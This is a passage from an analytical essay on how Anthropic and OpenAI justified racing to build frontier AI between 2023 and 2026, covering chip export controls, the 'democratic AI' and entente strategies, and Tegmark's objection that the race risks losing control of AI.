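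The opening post of *Anthropic AI made the right call* defends the release on different grounds. It argues that investors pay for the prospect of a monopoly, so a second company with an equally good model should make the field less profitable and attract less investment. That reasoning is sound for an ordinary market, but both companies went on to raise far more than they had in 2024. Without a competitor, OpenAI might have raised even more than the two did together, but that is hard to believe.

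Competition also made it much more expensive for Anthropic to stay close enough to the frontier for rivals to copy its safety practices. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, that frontier models in 2024 would cost around $1 billion, and that the next generation might cost $10 billion. A company that must raise ten times as much money for each generation has to sell harder and has more to lose from a pause.

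### An unannounced change

When Anthropic launched Claude 3, it gave a new reason for building frontier models. Its "hypothesis" was that a company can best steer AI towards good outcomes by working "at the frontier of AI development". A year earlier, it had justified these models mainly as objects of study and had treated speeding up the field as a drawback.

The order of events supports this, but only narrowly. ChatGPT and Google's response to it had started the race well before Anthropic stopped holding back, and Amodei said on Patel's podcast that this had changed what Anthropic did. OpenAI had also published its framework three months before Claude 3. But Anthropic's pitch to investors in the spring of 2023 shows that it was aiming for the front of the field before it had a scaling policy for other companies to copy.

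The race-to-the-top argument is not very sensitive to evidence, because it supports staying at the front whether or not rivals copy Anthropic. If they do, the strategy is working, and if they don't, Anthropic needs a better model to gain more influence. Anthropic never said what behaviour by its rivals would show that competition was doing more harm than its example did good. The Responsible Scaling Policy is much more sensitive, because Anthropic named in advance the results that would make it stop. Amodei told Perrigo that he could not yet credibly raise the alarm that Anthropic had promised for its pessimistic scenario.

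The policy did require Anthropic to pay for security and testing, and Anthropic had tied its hands in public, which is one of the costly signals that CSET describes. But it had not yet had to keep its most expensive promise. When Amodei spoke to CFR in early 2025, eighteen months after the policy took effect, Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2, and he expected to meet the next level's requirements without harming their "commercial viability". The new rationale and the company's commercial interest were both reasons to release Claude 3, so the release does not show which of them mattered more.

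Anthropic did worst at acknowledging the change. At the launch, it did not mention that it had once held a model back to avoid starting a race, or explain why that concern no longer applied. In the LessWrong discussion, an employee gave the reasonable explanation that the old strategy had been vague and that Anthropic had since replaced it with explicit rules about safeguards. Anthropic could have said this in two sentences when it announced the rules in September 2023. Readers who believed in the older restraint thought the rules added to it, and some of them supported the company or considered working there for that reason.

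The silence doesn't show that Amodei lied to Moskovitz or changed course for money. Anthropic may have sincerely thought it never made a promise, in which case it had nothing to retract. It also had a good argument that holding back a model protects nobody once others are selling an equally capable one. But Anthropic had benefited from a reputation for restraint without committing to it in writing, and it let the restraint lapse without telling the people who had relied on it. Anyone who received a private assurance from Anthropic after March 2024 therefore had good reason to ask for it in writing.

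## OpenAI, 2024–2026: "democratic AI" against authoritarian AI

In July 2024, less than five months after Anthropic released Claude 3, Altman made competition with authoritarian governments his main public argument for building AI quickly in America. He set out the case in a *Washington Post* article of 25 July, "Who will control the future of AI?"

### "There is no third option"

Altman described two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies would develop AI, spread its benefits and open access to it. In the other, authoritarian states or movements would use AI to "cement and expand their power". If they took the lead, he wrote, they would force companies to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens and build new cyberweapons. He asked for four things:

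- security measures, developed by companies together with the government, to stop hackers from stealing training data and *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it)
- many more data centres and power plants, built through public-private partnerships, and investment in training engineers
- a "commercial diplomacy" policy that would settle which chips, data and code could go into data centres abroad, and so draw more countries into an American-led coalition
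- new ways to set global norms, with a focus on safety, a role for poorer countries and a continuing dialogue with China

Altman's article came weeks after OpenAI named Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the National Security Agency, to its board's safety and security committee (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*).

Altman's only evidence about China was that it aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. He also quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will "become the ruler of the world". Both the target and the remark date from 2017. Altman named no Chinese model, gave no estimate of how many chips Chinese companies had and did not say how large the American lead was.

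The 2030 target is also weaker evidence than he suggested. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the race to AGI a "misleading narrative" and argues that Chinese strategy puts long-term development goals first. A government can want to lead in factory robots and hospital software without trying to build AGI, though its companies might build it anyway.

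Altman did not mention in the *Post* a third possibility he had raised in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that AI could escape human control. Nor did he mention that a democracy or a company might misuse its lead. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* reports that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell also noticed he had left out the effect of AI's electricity use on the climate. She noted, too, that he worried about hackers taking training data from OpenAI but not about OpenAI "stealing training data from the people who created it".

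The *New Yorker* has since reported that Altman used a stronger version of the argument in private. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the claim that in 2017, while seeking government money for OpenAI, he told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and one official called the story a "sales pitch". That same year, OpenAI's founders were working out how much computing power they would need. If the report is right, Altman had already tried to raise money by citing a Chinese threat, on poor evidence, years before 2024.

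### The blueprint and Stargate

OpenAI (2025) released its Economic Blueprint on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office. Altman had given about $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, according to *OpenAI urges US to prioritize AI funding, regulation*. The version updated that February, OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), estimated that $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects and warned that the money would go to projects backed by China if America did not attract it. It did not explain why investors would not instead build in Europe or put their money into something else.

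OpenAI asked the federal government to promise to buy the output of new AI infrastructure and to reduce the risk of lending for its construction, since private markets might not fund it all. Companies that need data centres, including OpenAI, would gain most, because lenders charge less when taxpayers carry part of the risk. The public would gain jobs and power plants if demand for AI kept growing, but could bear losses if it did not.

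OpenAI also wanted companies that voluntarily let the government test their models to get relief from state rules. It compared those rules to Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk in front of every car with a flag.

Eight days after the blueprint, Altman stood beside Trump to announce Stargate. The Decoder describes it as a joint venture of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX that aims to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure by 2029. It would give OpenAI the computing power it had long been short of and Oracle a very large customer.

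In a policy paper that June, OpenAI (2025) argued that Stargate would protect national security "by ensuring that the AI we advance is shaped by democratic principles". It also pointed out that China had approved ten new nuclear reactors in 2024. The reactors are relevant because data centres need a great deal of electricity, although OpenAI did not estimate how much of their power would go to AI. But the location of a data centre does not make the AI trained there democratic, because a government could use a model trained in the United States to watch its citizens just as well as one trained in China.

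### DeepSeek, copyright and state laws

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a week after the blueprint came out. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, cited R1 when he wrote to the White House on 13 March 2025 about the administration's planned AI policy. Lehane (2025) thought R1 was at best as capable as several American models, but he called it noteworthy "as a gauge of the state of this competition" and said it showed that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled, and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models to cause harm.

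Lehane wanted American companies to keep the right to train on copyrighted works under *fair use*, a doctrine that allows some uses of a work without its owner's permission. He called this a matter of national security. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and Americans lost fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had a direct interest, because the *New York Times*, the *Chicago Tribune* and other publishers were suing it.

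The argument is partly right, since a Chinese developer can probably ignore an American copyright ruling. But American companies that lost fair use would not be left without data. They could still buy licences, though buying them from millions of small owners might be impractical.

Lehane counted 781 state AI bills and argued that they benefited China, because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. He proposed that companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis." Companies that volunteered for federal tests would be protected from binding state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such rules was SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. The governor had vetoed it in September 2024.

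Fortune (2025) contrasted this request with the many times Altman had "begged for AI regulation". Other companies wanted the same thing. According to Just Security, Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies' chief executives, also complained to the White House about a patchwork of state laws. A company can prefer one set of rules to fifty whether or not it is worried about autocracies.

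Lehane repeated the requests for loans and guarantees, and asked the government to buy AI faster. He wrote that approval of a cloud service for federal use took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in business. He suggested faster approval for companies that met certain criteria, which could include having a model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking. OpenAI would easily have met that criterion, which might have excluded small newcomers.

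### The first partner

Lehane also proposed sorting countries into three tiers. The first was for countries that used AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens", and the second was for countries with a history of letting export-controlled chips leak to China. The third was for China and a few countries aligned with it, all of which the United States would bar from "democratic AI systems". He adapted the scheme from a Biden administration rule that limited how many advanced chips most countries could import, but OpenAI wanted more countries in the first tier and no limits on their imports. This would have given American chipmakers and AI companies a larger market, which Lehane described in sales terms as the entire world less China "and its few allies".

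On 7 May OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries. It offered governments help with data centres, a version of ChatGPT for their citizens and a jointly financed fund for start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI wanted to start with ten projects. The governments would get local computing power and more control over their data, though they would depend on an American supplier. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) called global expansion one key to making OpenAI's "massive investments pay off".

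The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties, became the first partner later that month. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and Emirati investment in American Stargate sites, under a programme "rooted in democratic values".

The Emirates could qualify because of how OpenAI defined democratic AI. Its examples of democratic principles were people's freedom to choose how they use AI, a free market, and preventing governments from using AI to amass control. A country can claim to follow all of these without holding an election. Its claim to follow the last is hard to rely on if it has no legal opposition, and the announcement didn't name anyone who would check whether the claim was true.

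Altman had asked Americans to choose between allies who would share AI's benefits and authoritarian governments that would use AI to hold on to power. Ten months later, OpenAI's first partner in its programme for democratic AI was the United Arab Emirates, which has an authoritarian government. In OpenAI's defence, the Emirates would probably have built large data centres anyway, possibly with Chinese equipment, and an American partner can insist on precautions. In a paper on the programme, OpenAI promised that strong security standards would remain central to it. This is a respectable argument for keeping a rich country out of China's orbit, but it does not reconcile the partnership with the choice Altman had described.

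### Doubts about chip controls

In March 2025 Lehane recommended strict controls on chips for China, and suggested extending them to the chips needed to run models at large scale. Altman sounded unconvinced in August, when CNBC (2025) asked him whether it would be reassuring if fewer advanced chips reached China. "My instinct is that doesn't work", he said. He explained that the United States might control the wrong thing, and that China could build its own chip factories or find other workarounds. He also thought China could probably outpace the United States in building capacity to run models.

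Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had assessed the controls more favourably that January. She told Fortune (2025) that Huawei had to rely on a Chinese manufacturer about two generations behind the leading edge, which was "a meaningful disadvantage". She had mixed feelings about whether imposing the controls had been wise, because they had alerted China to the importance of chips, but she thought it made no sense to abandon them after that. She and Altman could both be right if the controls hold China back for some years while giving it a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

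OpenAI's official position on export controls weakened during 2026. In *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*, Stan (2026) found that the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June had one line about strengthening export controls, and that the line did not name China.

*OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in July that it sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to the Chinese military. The sales are legal, and Lehane's tiers would have applied to countries, not to the nationality of a customer's owner. Even so, a ban that Alibaba can avoid by registering a company in Singapore would do little to keep American AI from China.

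Altman continued to talk about democracies against authoritarians, including before Congress (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*). But in February, Business Today (2026) reported that he also saw long-term global risks in concentrating advanced AI "within a single company or nation", and he repeated the concern in August (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). A lasting American lead would itself concentrate power in one nation, unless the coalition shared AI as widely as he had promised. *AI's manifesto war* (Axios, 2026) reports that by late July he was also talking to the White House about tools that would let the government pace AI development if necessary.

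In October, congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico that OpenAI had stopped pushing for chip controls, just as supporters in Congress were counting on the company. One aide said, "Silence is doing Nvidia's work for it." Nvidia had bought a $30 billion stake in OpenAI that February and agreed in August to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data centre that OpenAI would lease. A lobbyist blamed the silence on its reluctance to challenge Trump. But within a month, OpenAI was backing a push in Congress to restrict China's access to AI chips, according to Bloomberg (cited in Seyfferth, 2026, *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*).

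### Public support, voluntary safety

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group for AI safety laws, responded to Altman's article the day it appeared. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, he called the article's safety component "vaporware", meaning software that is advertised but never delivered. He thought Altman was asking for investments that would benefit OpenAI while offering only vague suggestions about an international body in the distant future. Scott Bade, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that every emerging technology sector wants to be a "national champion" subsidised by the government, and that Altman wanted this for AI.

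Altman had a good case for two of his requests, security and infrastructure. Even Green-Lowe agreed with him about cybersecurity and clear export controls. Someone who steals a model's weights gets for almost nothing a model that cost its developer a fortune to train, so a lead may not last without security. Altman told Axios that states had to help provide data centres, power and water, and that the long time this took was "all the more reason to get going". Lehane wrote that a new transmission line can take ten years or more, largely because of permits that only governments can grant. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) again told the White House that America's lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy.

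Lehane gave two rules of thumb that help estimate how long a lead better infrastructure would give. A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence. The cost of using AI of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. If training costs fall equally fast, a country with a tenth of America's resources will reach each level of ability one year after America does. If they fall only threefold a year, the country will be a little over two years behind.

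On these assumptions, infrastructure helps decide who leads, but even a tenfold advantage gives a lead of only a year or two. That time could matter enormously if the leader used it to make its systems safe. In the *Post*, Altman did not propose that American companies use any of their lead for this, although it is the best reason for someone worried about AI safety to want them ahead.

The importance of infrastructure also doesn't explain why the government should ask for so little in return. It could guarantee loans only for companies that let independent experts test their models and accept the results. In the blueprint, OpenAI accepted some responsibilities, such as keeping sexual images of children out of its systems and labelling AI-made pictures, but it left testing for catastrophic dangers voluntary.

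### The distance from 2023

Altman had asked for much stricter rules only fourteen months before the article.

| | Altman in 2023 | Altman in July 2024 | Lehane in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for the most capable models | A federal licence, with compulsory safety tests | No domestic rules proposed; several possible international bodies | Voluntary cooperation, rewarded with protection from state rules |
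| China | A country that global rules must cover, with researchers whose help the world needs | A rival with which America must keep talking | A rival that America should bar from democratic AI |
| Main dangers | Misaligned AI, misuse and an autocracy with a decisive lead | Authoritarian governments taking the lead | China taking the lead, helped by American regulation |

The table exaggerates the change a little, because Altman made his warmest remarks about Chinese researchers in his speech to the Beijing conference. But his Senate testimony and Lehane's submission both advised the American government on AI policy, so a difference in audience doesn't fully explain why their requests differed. The administration had changed in between, and Lehane opened by quoting Trump on "global dominance". In 2023 Altman had told senators that "society as a whole" and "governments as a whole" should decide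 which values to give AI, according to The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*.

The order of events counts against OpenAI. Altman's evidence in July 2024 was seven years old, and he could have cited it before he went on record in Beijing calling for cooperation. He may have known of more recent Chinese progress, but he did not mention any. The search for money to build chip factories and data centres, by contrast, was only months old when the article appeared. OpenAI's blueprint already included its requests on state laws, public data and federal support before DeepSeek released R1. By Lehane's own account, only the copyright proposals went beyond it.

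OpenAI also kept its conclusion when one of Altman's predictions failed. He had written that authoritarian regimes would "keep a close hold" on AI's benefits. DeepSeek then released R1 for free, and Lehane treated its being free as part of the threat, because users would give up their privacy and security. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which anyone could download. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called it a very good model and was surprised that the Chinese state allowed its release. If both hoarding AI and giving it away count as signs of the same danger, neither is strong evidence of it, though a free model can still spread a government's influence and China may stop such releases once it is ahead.

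OpenAI stood to gain from nearly everything it asked for. The exception was chip controls, which would hurt Nvidia, its main supplier and a large investor. OpenAI also wavered most on this request. Its support for new restrictions in November 2026 is therefore better evidence of sincerity than the blueprint or the submission.

Altman acknowledged the change only in part. He recalled in the *Post* that he had once proposed an agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and said it was one of several possible models. He did not mention the licensing rules he had asked the Senate for or explain why he no longer asked for them. By the following March, OpenAI was asking for protection from state safety rules and had dropped his call for a dialogue with China.

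NonZero Newsletter, which criticises both companies' use of China in lobbying, finds Altman's hawkishness more opportunistic than Amodei's. The record of OpenAI's requests supports the part about Altman. He may well have feared a Chinese lead since 2017, and OpenAI's financial interests don't rule that out. But the need for data centres explains why he made that fear central to his case in 2024 better than anything he cited about China, and OpenAI's commercial interests explain most of the policies it tied to that case.

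## Anthropic, 2023–June 2026: why democracies must lead

On 25 July 2023, a year before Altman's article in the *Washington Post*, Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee why America should keep its lead in AI. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) asked why anyone who thought AI so dangerous would develop it. He answered that its benefits could be profound, and that the best protection against powerful AI often involves powerful AI. He also applied the inevitability argument to countries, arguing that if America gave up AI, its "power, risks, and moral dilemmas" would pass to adversaries with different values.

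His first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the trained models on companies' servers, to maintain the American lead and keep AI away from "bad actors". His main concern was people who might make biological weapons, since he expected that AI could fill in the missing steps for them within two to three years. He did not name China in the written testimony.

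Amodei also suggested that Congress require new models to pass safety tests. He warned that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", but said this "may be a necessary outcome". He argued that controls on the supply chain would give America the "breathing room" to impose such standards without losing its lead. In Hendrix's transcript of his opening statement, Amodei repeated the point about breathing room but did not mention the slowdown.

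Anthropic was therefore asking for an American lead and control over chips less than five months after *Core views* and long before Trump returned to office. The purpose of the lead changed later. Amodei came to treat authoritarian rule as a danger comparable to uncontrollable AI, and he became much less willing to accept a slowdown in AI.

### The entente strategy

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Amodei published in October 2024, is mostly about how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty. But Amodei saw "no strong reason to believe" that AI would favour democracy in the same way, because it could also give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He concluded that democracies had to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived. His "current guess" at how to get it was the entente strategy, named after a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation, with roughly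 the same plan:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, scales up AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them.
2. It uses the resulting advantage, which might be only temporary, to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei called this the stick.
3. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. This is the carrot, and he compared it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology.
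4. As the coalition grows, its worst adversaries become isolated, until they do better by giving up the contest and taking the same bargain as everyone else.
5. The democracies turn their lead into a lasting advantage, which Amodei called an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

He hoped that democracies would then use their AI to get uncensored information to people living under autocrats. He added that all this would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance carrot and stick.

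In 2023 Amodei wanted America to have a lead partly so that it could require strict safety tests without falling behind. When he set out the entente strategy, he did not mention tests, and the plan now included "scaling quickly".

The fourth step depends most on other governments. A nuclear-armed state that sees a hostile coalition approaching military superiority might accept the bargain, but it might also sabotage data centres or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, while it still could. A temporary advantage increases this risk, because the coalition would have to press its demands before the advantage ran out, and its adversaries would know that.

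### From one essay to a company position

Two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Amodei made the argument to the incoming administration in *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025), published in The Wall Street Journal on 6 January. He wrote it with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. They urged Trump to secure a "historic advantage" for America and other free countries, partly through strong export controls. The article named China as the rival and gave the argument a deadline within Trump's term.

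The following month, after an international AI summit in Paris, Anthropic made the argument as a company. It called the summit a "missed opportunity" and named three subjects for the next one. The first was ensuring that democracies led and that authoritarian countries did not use AI for "global military dominance". The second was the dangers of misuse and uncontrollable AI, and the third was disruption to jobs. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reports that in March the company asked the White House for tighter chip controls and government oversight of national security tests on models.

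Anthropic did not always distinguish a lead for democracies from a lead for America. In a later statement Amodei wrote that the company wanted "to maintain America's lead in AI", a goal he believed it shared with the Trump administration. In December 2025 Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and chip-making tools was the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) close the gap with the United States.

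At Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei compared selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026)). His next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out on 26 January, when Anthropic's coding tools were "the talk of Silicon Valley", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In it, he ranked the CCP first among the actors who might use AI to seize power, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. As the head of an AI company, he found it "somewhat awkward" to include the last group.

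After ranking democracies second, he proposed limits on them. He argued that they should use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He was less sure about autonomous weapons. He thought Ukraine or Taiwan might need them, but feared that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* points out that he considered the same tools legitimate against autocracies.

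He also wrote that the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going and nobody could make them stop. He thought that at most "slight moderation" was possible. Chip controls would hold autocracies back for a few years, he argued, and democracies could use this buffer to build AI more carefully while still winning comfortably.

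### Two scenarios and a coalition

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic said the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted at once. It also compared two possible scenarios for 2028.

| | Democracies well ahead | China close behind |
|---|---|---|
| What governments did | Closed loopholes in chip controls, disrupted distillation and promoted American AI | Left the loopholes open or loosened the controls |
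| Gap between the best models | 12–24 months, and growing | A few months |
| World market | Runs mostly on American AI | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Computer security | Defenders in democracies close off many routes of attack | Chinese hackers gain access to more infrastructure |
| Relations with Beijing | America has the leverage to encourage cooperation on AI | China helps to shape the world's rules for AI |

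Anthropic warned that better American models would not be enough if China adopted slightly weaker ones faster and sold them more cheaply. It did not include a scenario in which America leads but loses control of its own AI, or one in which both countries agree to slow down.

In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, returned to the coalition. Its members would share chips, defend one another, coordinate their safety rules and deny the supply chain to outsiders. In 2024 the price of admission had been support for promoting democracy. Now members had to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home like those he proposed for the United States:

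- Autonomous weapons would answer to courts and legislatures, perhaps through an "off switch" in the hands of judges or a legal panel.
- The government could not use fully autonomous weapons inside the country, including for law enforcement.
- It could no longer buy people's data from private companies and analyse it in bulk.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have the right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

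These conditions are much stricter than OpenAI's definition of democratic AI, which the United Arab Emirates could satisfy. But Amodei also wanted to admit "less naturally aligned" countries if they met the standards, and he didn't say who would check whether they did.

### Mythos Preview as evidence

Both the May paper and the June essay rely heavily on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026. Mythos Preview can find flaws in software without human help and combine them into an attack. According to Anthropic, the makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. The company argued that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. In June, Amodei wrote that Mythos Preview proved "beyond doubt" that AI models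 now had strategic consequences for whole nations.

The Firefox result is good evidence for this, because it comes from real software that people outside Anthropic maintain. It doesn't show that AI will determine the balance of power, because the same ability helps defenders repair their systems. Amodei had written in January that defence might be able to keep up with attack in computer security, unlike in biology.

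Anthropic, a private company, had the first use of Mythos Preview, a dangerous model built in a democracy, and then chose which partners could also use it. Amodei wrote in June that AI would soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. His case for a democratic lead therefore depends on controls over both, and most of the controls he proposed did not yet exist.

### The argument step by step

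Across these texts, Anthropic's reasoning has four premises:

1. Powerful AI will soon decide which countries have military and economic power.
2. Authoritarian governments would use it to repress their own people and dominate others.
3. Nobody can persuade or force those governments to stop developing it.
4. When rivals are close together, both neglect safety.

It follows, according to Anthropic, that a large lead for democracies is safer than a close race.

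Amodei illustrated the first premise by comparing a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that even nuclear weapons might not protect the weaker side, because AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, though he admitted that this might be impossible. He also feared a "runaway advantage", in which the leading AI designs its successors and nobody can catch up. Yet in *Machines of Loving Grace* he had argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, and that slower processes, such as physical experiments, would limit what it achieves. An army needs factories as well as intelligence, so a year's lead in AI may matter less than his comparison suggests.

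The second premise is the strongest. The Chinese government already uses facial recognition and mass monitoring of communications in Xinjiang. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some refuse, whereas AI might not. But a lead of one or two years would not prevent this kind of repression. It would be much better at protecting other countries from conquest. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China gets the American models' 2028 abilities in 2029 or 2030, and it could then use them on its own citizens. Chip controls would help somewhat, because monitoring a billion people with AI takes a lot of computing power.

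The third premise is partly a judgement about politics. Amodei made an exception for biological weapons, since even dictators do not want terrorists to have them. Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and argues that these go best when America is far ahead. A large lead could also make agreement harder, because a country far behind has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it there. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, and accepted limits on its long-range missiles in 1972, when the two were roughly level. This is only one precedent, but it is evidence against the assumption that a bigger lead always makes cooperation easier.

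For the fourth premise, Anthropic cited the poor safety record of Chinese laboratories. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When the American government tested models with a common jailbreaking method, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But these laboratories were behind, so the figures don't show that closing the gap makes anyone careless. The closest race is also between American companies, and a lead over China does nothing to slow it. In January, Amodei proposed governing that race by law, but he conceded that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals.

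### How much of the lead could anyone spend?

The conclusion also depends on someone using the lead for safety. Anthropic cited an estimate that stronger restrictions would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. This advantage can be roughly converted into time using the growth rates Amodei estimated in his 2023 testimony: the number of chips used in training grew two- to fivefold a year, chip speed doubled every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency doubled every year. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 6- to 20-fold a year. If those rates still held, a rival with an eleventh of the computing power and equally good algorithms would be 10 to 17 months behind, which is near the lower end of Anthropic's target.

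Anthropic calls a gap of a few months neck and neck. If democracies always wanted to stay at least six months ahead, a 12-month lead would leave them six months for caution and a 24-month lead would leave 18. Even six months is useful, since OpenAI spent little more than that testing and improving GPT-4. But in Anthropic's favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, and the paper does not describe any developer holding back a model or testing it for longer. America could be careful and still extend its lead if China slowed down even more, but Anthropic did not say it expected this. It described the lead as breathing room for setting rules and norms.

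The argument for a democratic lead also doesn't show that Anthropic itself has to build frontier models. OpenAI and Google would keep America ahead without it, and Amodei wrote in January that if one company did not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". Keeping democracies ahead is a reason to restrict chips and protect model weights, but to justify building its own models, Anthropic still has to rely on its older claims that safety research requires them and that its rivals copy its good practice.

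### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, attacked the entente strategy the same month Amodei published it. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argued that the contest was a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but everyone loses a suicide race if anyone finishes it. He wrote that developers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a country that won would soon lose power to its own machines. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He would not believe a company that claimed to have a secret plan, because a company that might lose the race should want its rivals to know how to control their AGI.

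Tegmark wanted countries to build only "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals. Each government would set safety standards in its own interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and developers could not proceed with AGI until they could show with numbers that it was safe. The United States and China would then both have reason to press other countries to do the same. The plan needs no treaty at the start, but it works only if both governments believe that uncontrolled AGI would hurt them more than help them.

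Amodei agrees that AI might escape control, but he doesn't think it probably will. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he called the theoretical case for near-certain disaster a "vague conceptual argument" that people had mistaken for proof. He thought people had good odds of overcoming the risks if they acted carefully. A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* thought the central question was whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism, and suspected that Amodei considered authoritarianism much more likely.

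| | AI escapes control | An autocracy dominates, if people keep control | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk, close race | 20% | 40% | 52% |
| Moderate risk, long lead not spent on safety | 20% | 10% | 28% |
| Moderate risk, long lead spent on safety | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Extreme risk, close race | 90% | 40% | 94% |
| Extreme risk, long lead not spent on safety | 90% | 10% | 91% |

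If the risk of losing control of AI is moderate, a long lead is well worth having even if nobody uses it to improve safety. If the risk is extreme, it hardly matters who is ahead, as Tegmark argues. The table does not account for any danger added by pursuing a lead. If rushing to get ahead raised the chance of losing control from the moderate estimate of 20% to more than about 47%, a long lead would be worse than a close race.

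Tegmark thought that pursuing the entente would do this, because it "virtually guarantees" that China will race too and that both sides will cut corners. Current Affairs, an American magazine, likewise argued that the logic of "if we don't build it, they will" makes an arms race necessary. Anthropic has replied that China was already competing. In the May paper it pointed out that Beijing started its main chip programmes years before US export controls. That is a fair answer about chips, but it doesn't show that Beijing was already racing to build AGI. In the same paper Anthropic quoted a Chinese security analyst who wrote, after Mythos Preview, that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. Anthropic offered this as a sign of America's lead, but people who feel that far behind usually try to catch up.

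The newsletter ChinaTalk asked Amodei how he reconciled export controls with years of warnings about racing. He said the two were not really opposed, because if America and China were "neck and neck at every stage", it would be rational for both to keep pushing, and nothing would stop them.

This reply works better for export controls than for the strategy as a whole. Denying China chips extends America's lead by slowing China down, which gives America time. Scaling quickly can also extend the lead, but it uses up that time and brings the dangerous systems closer. Someone who accepts everything Amodei believes about China could therefore support the chip controls and still want American companies to go more slowly.

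### Order, sensitivity and acknowledgement

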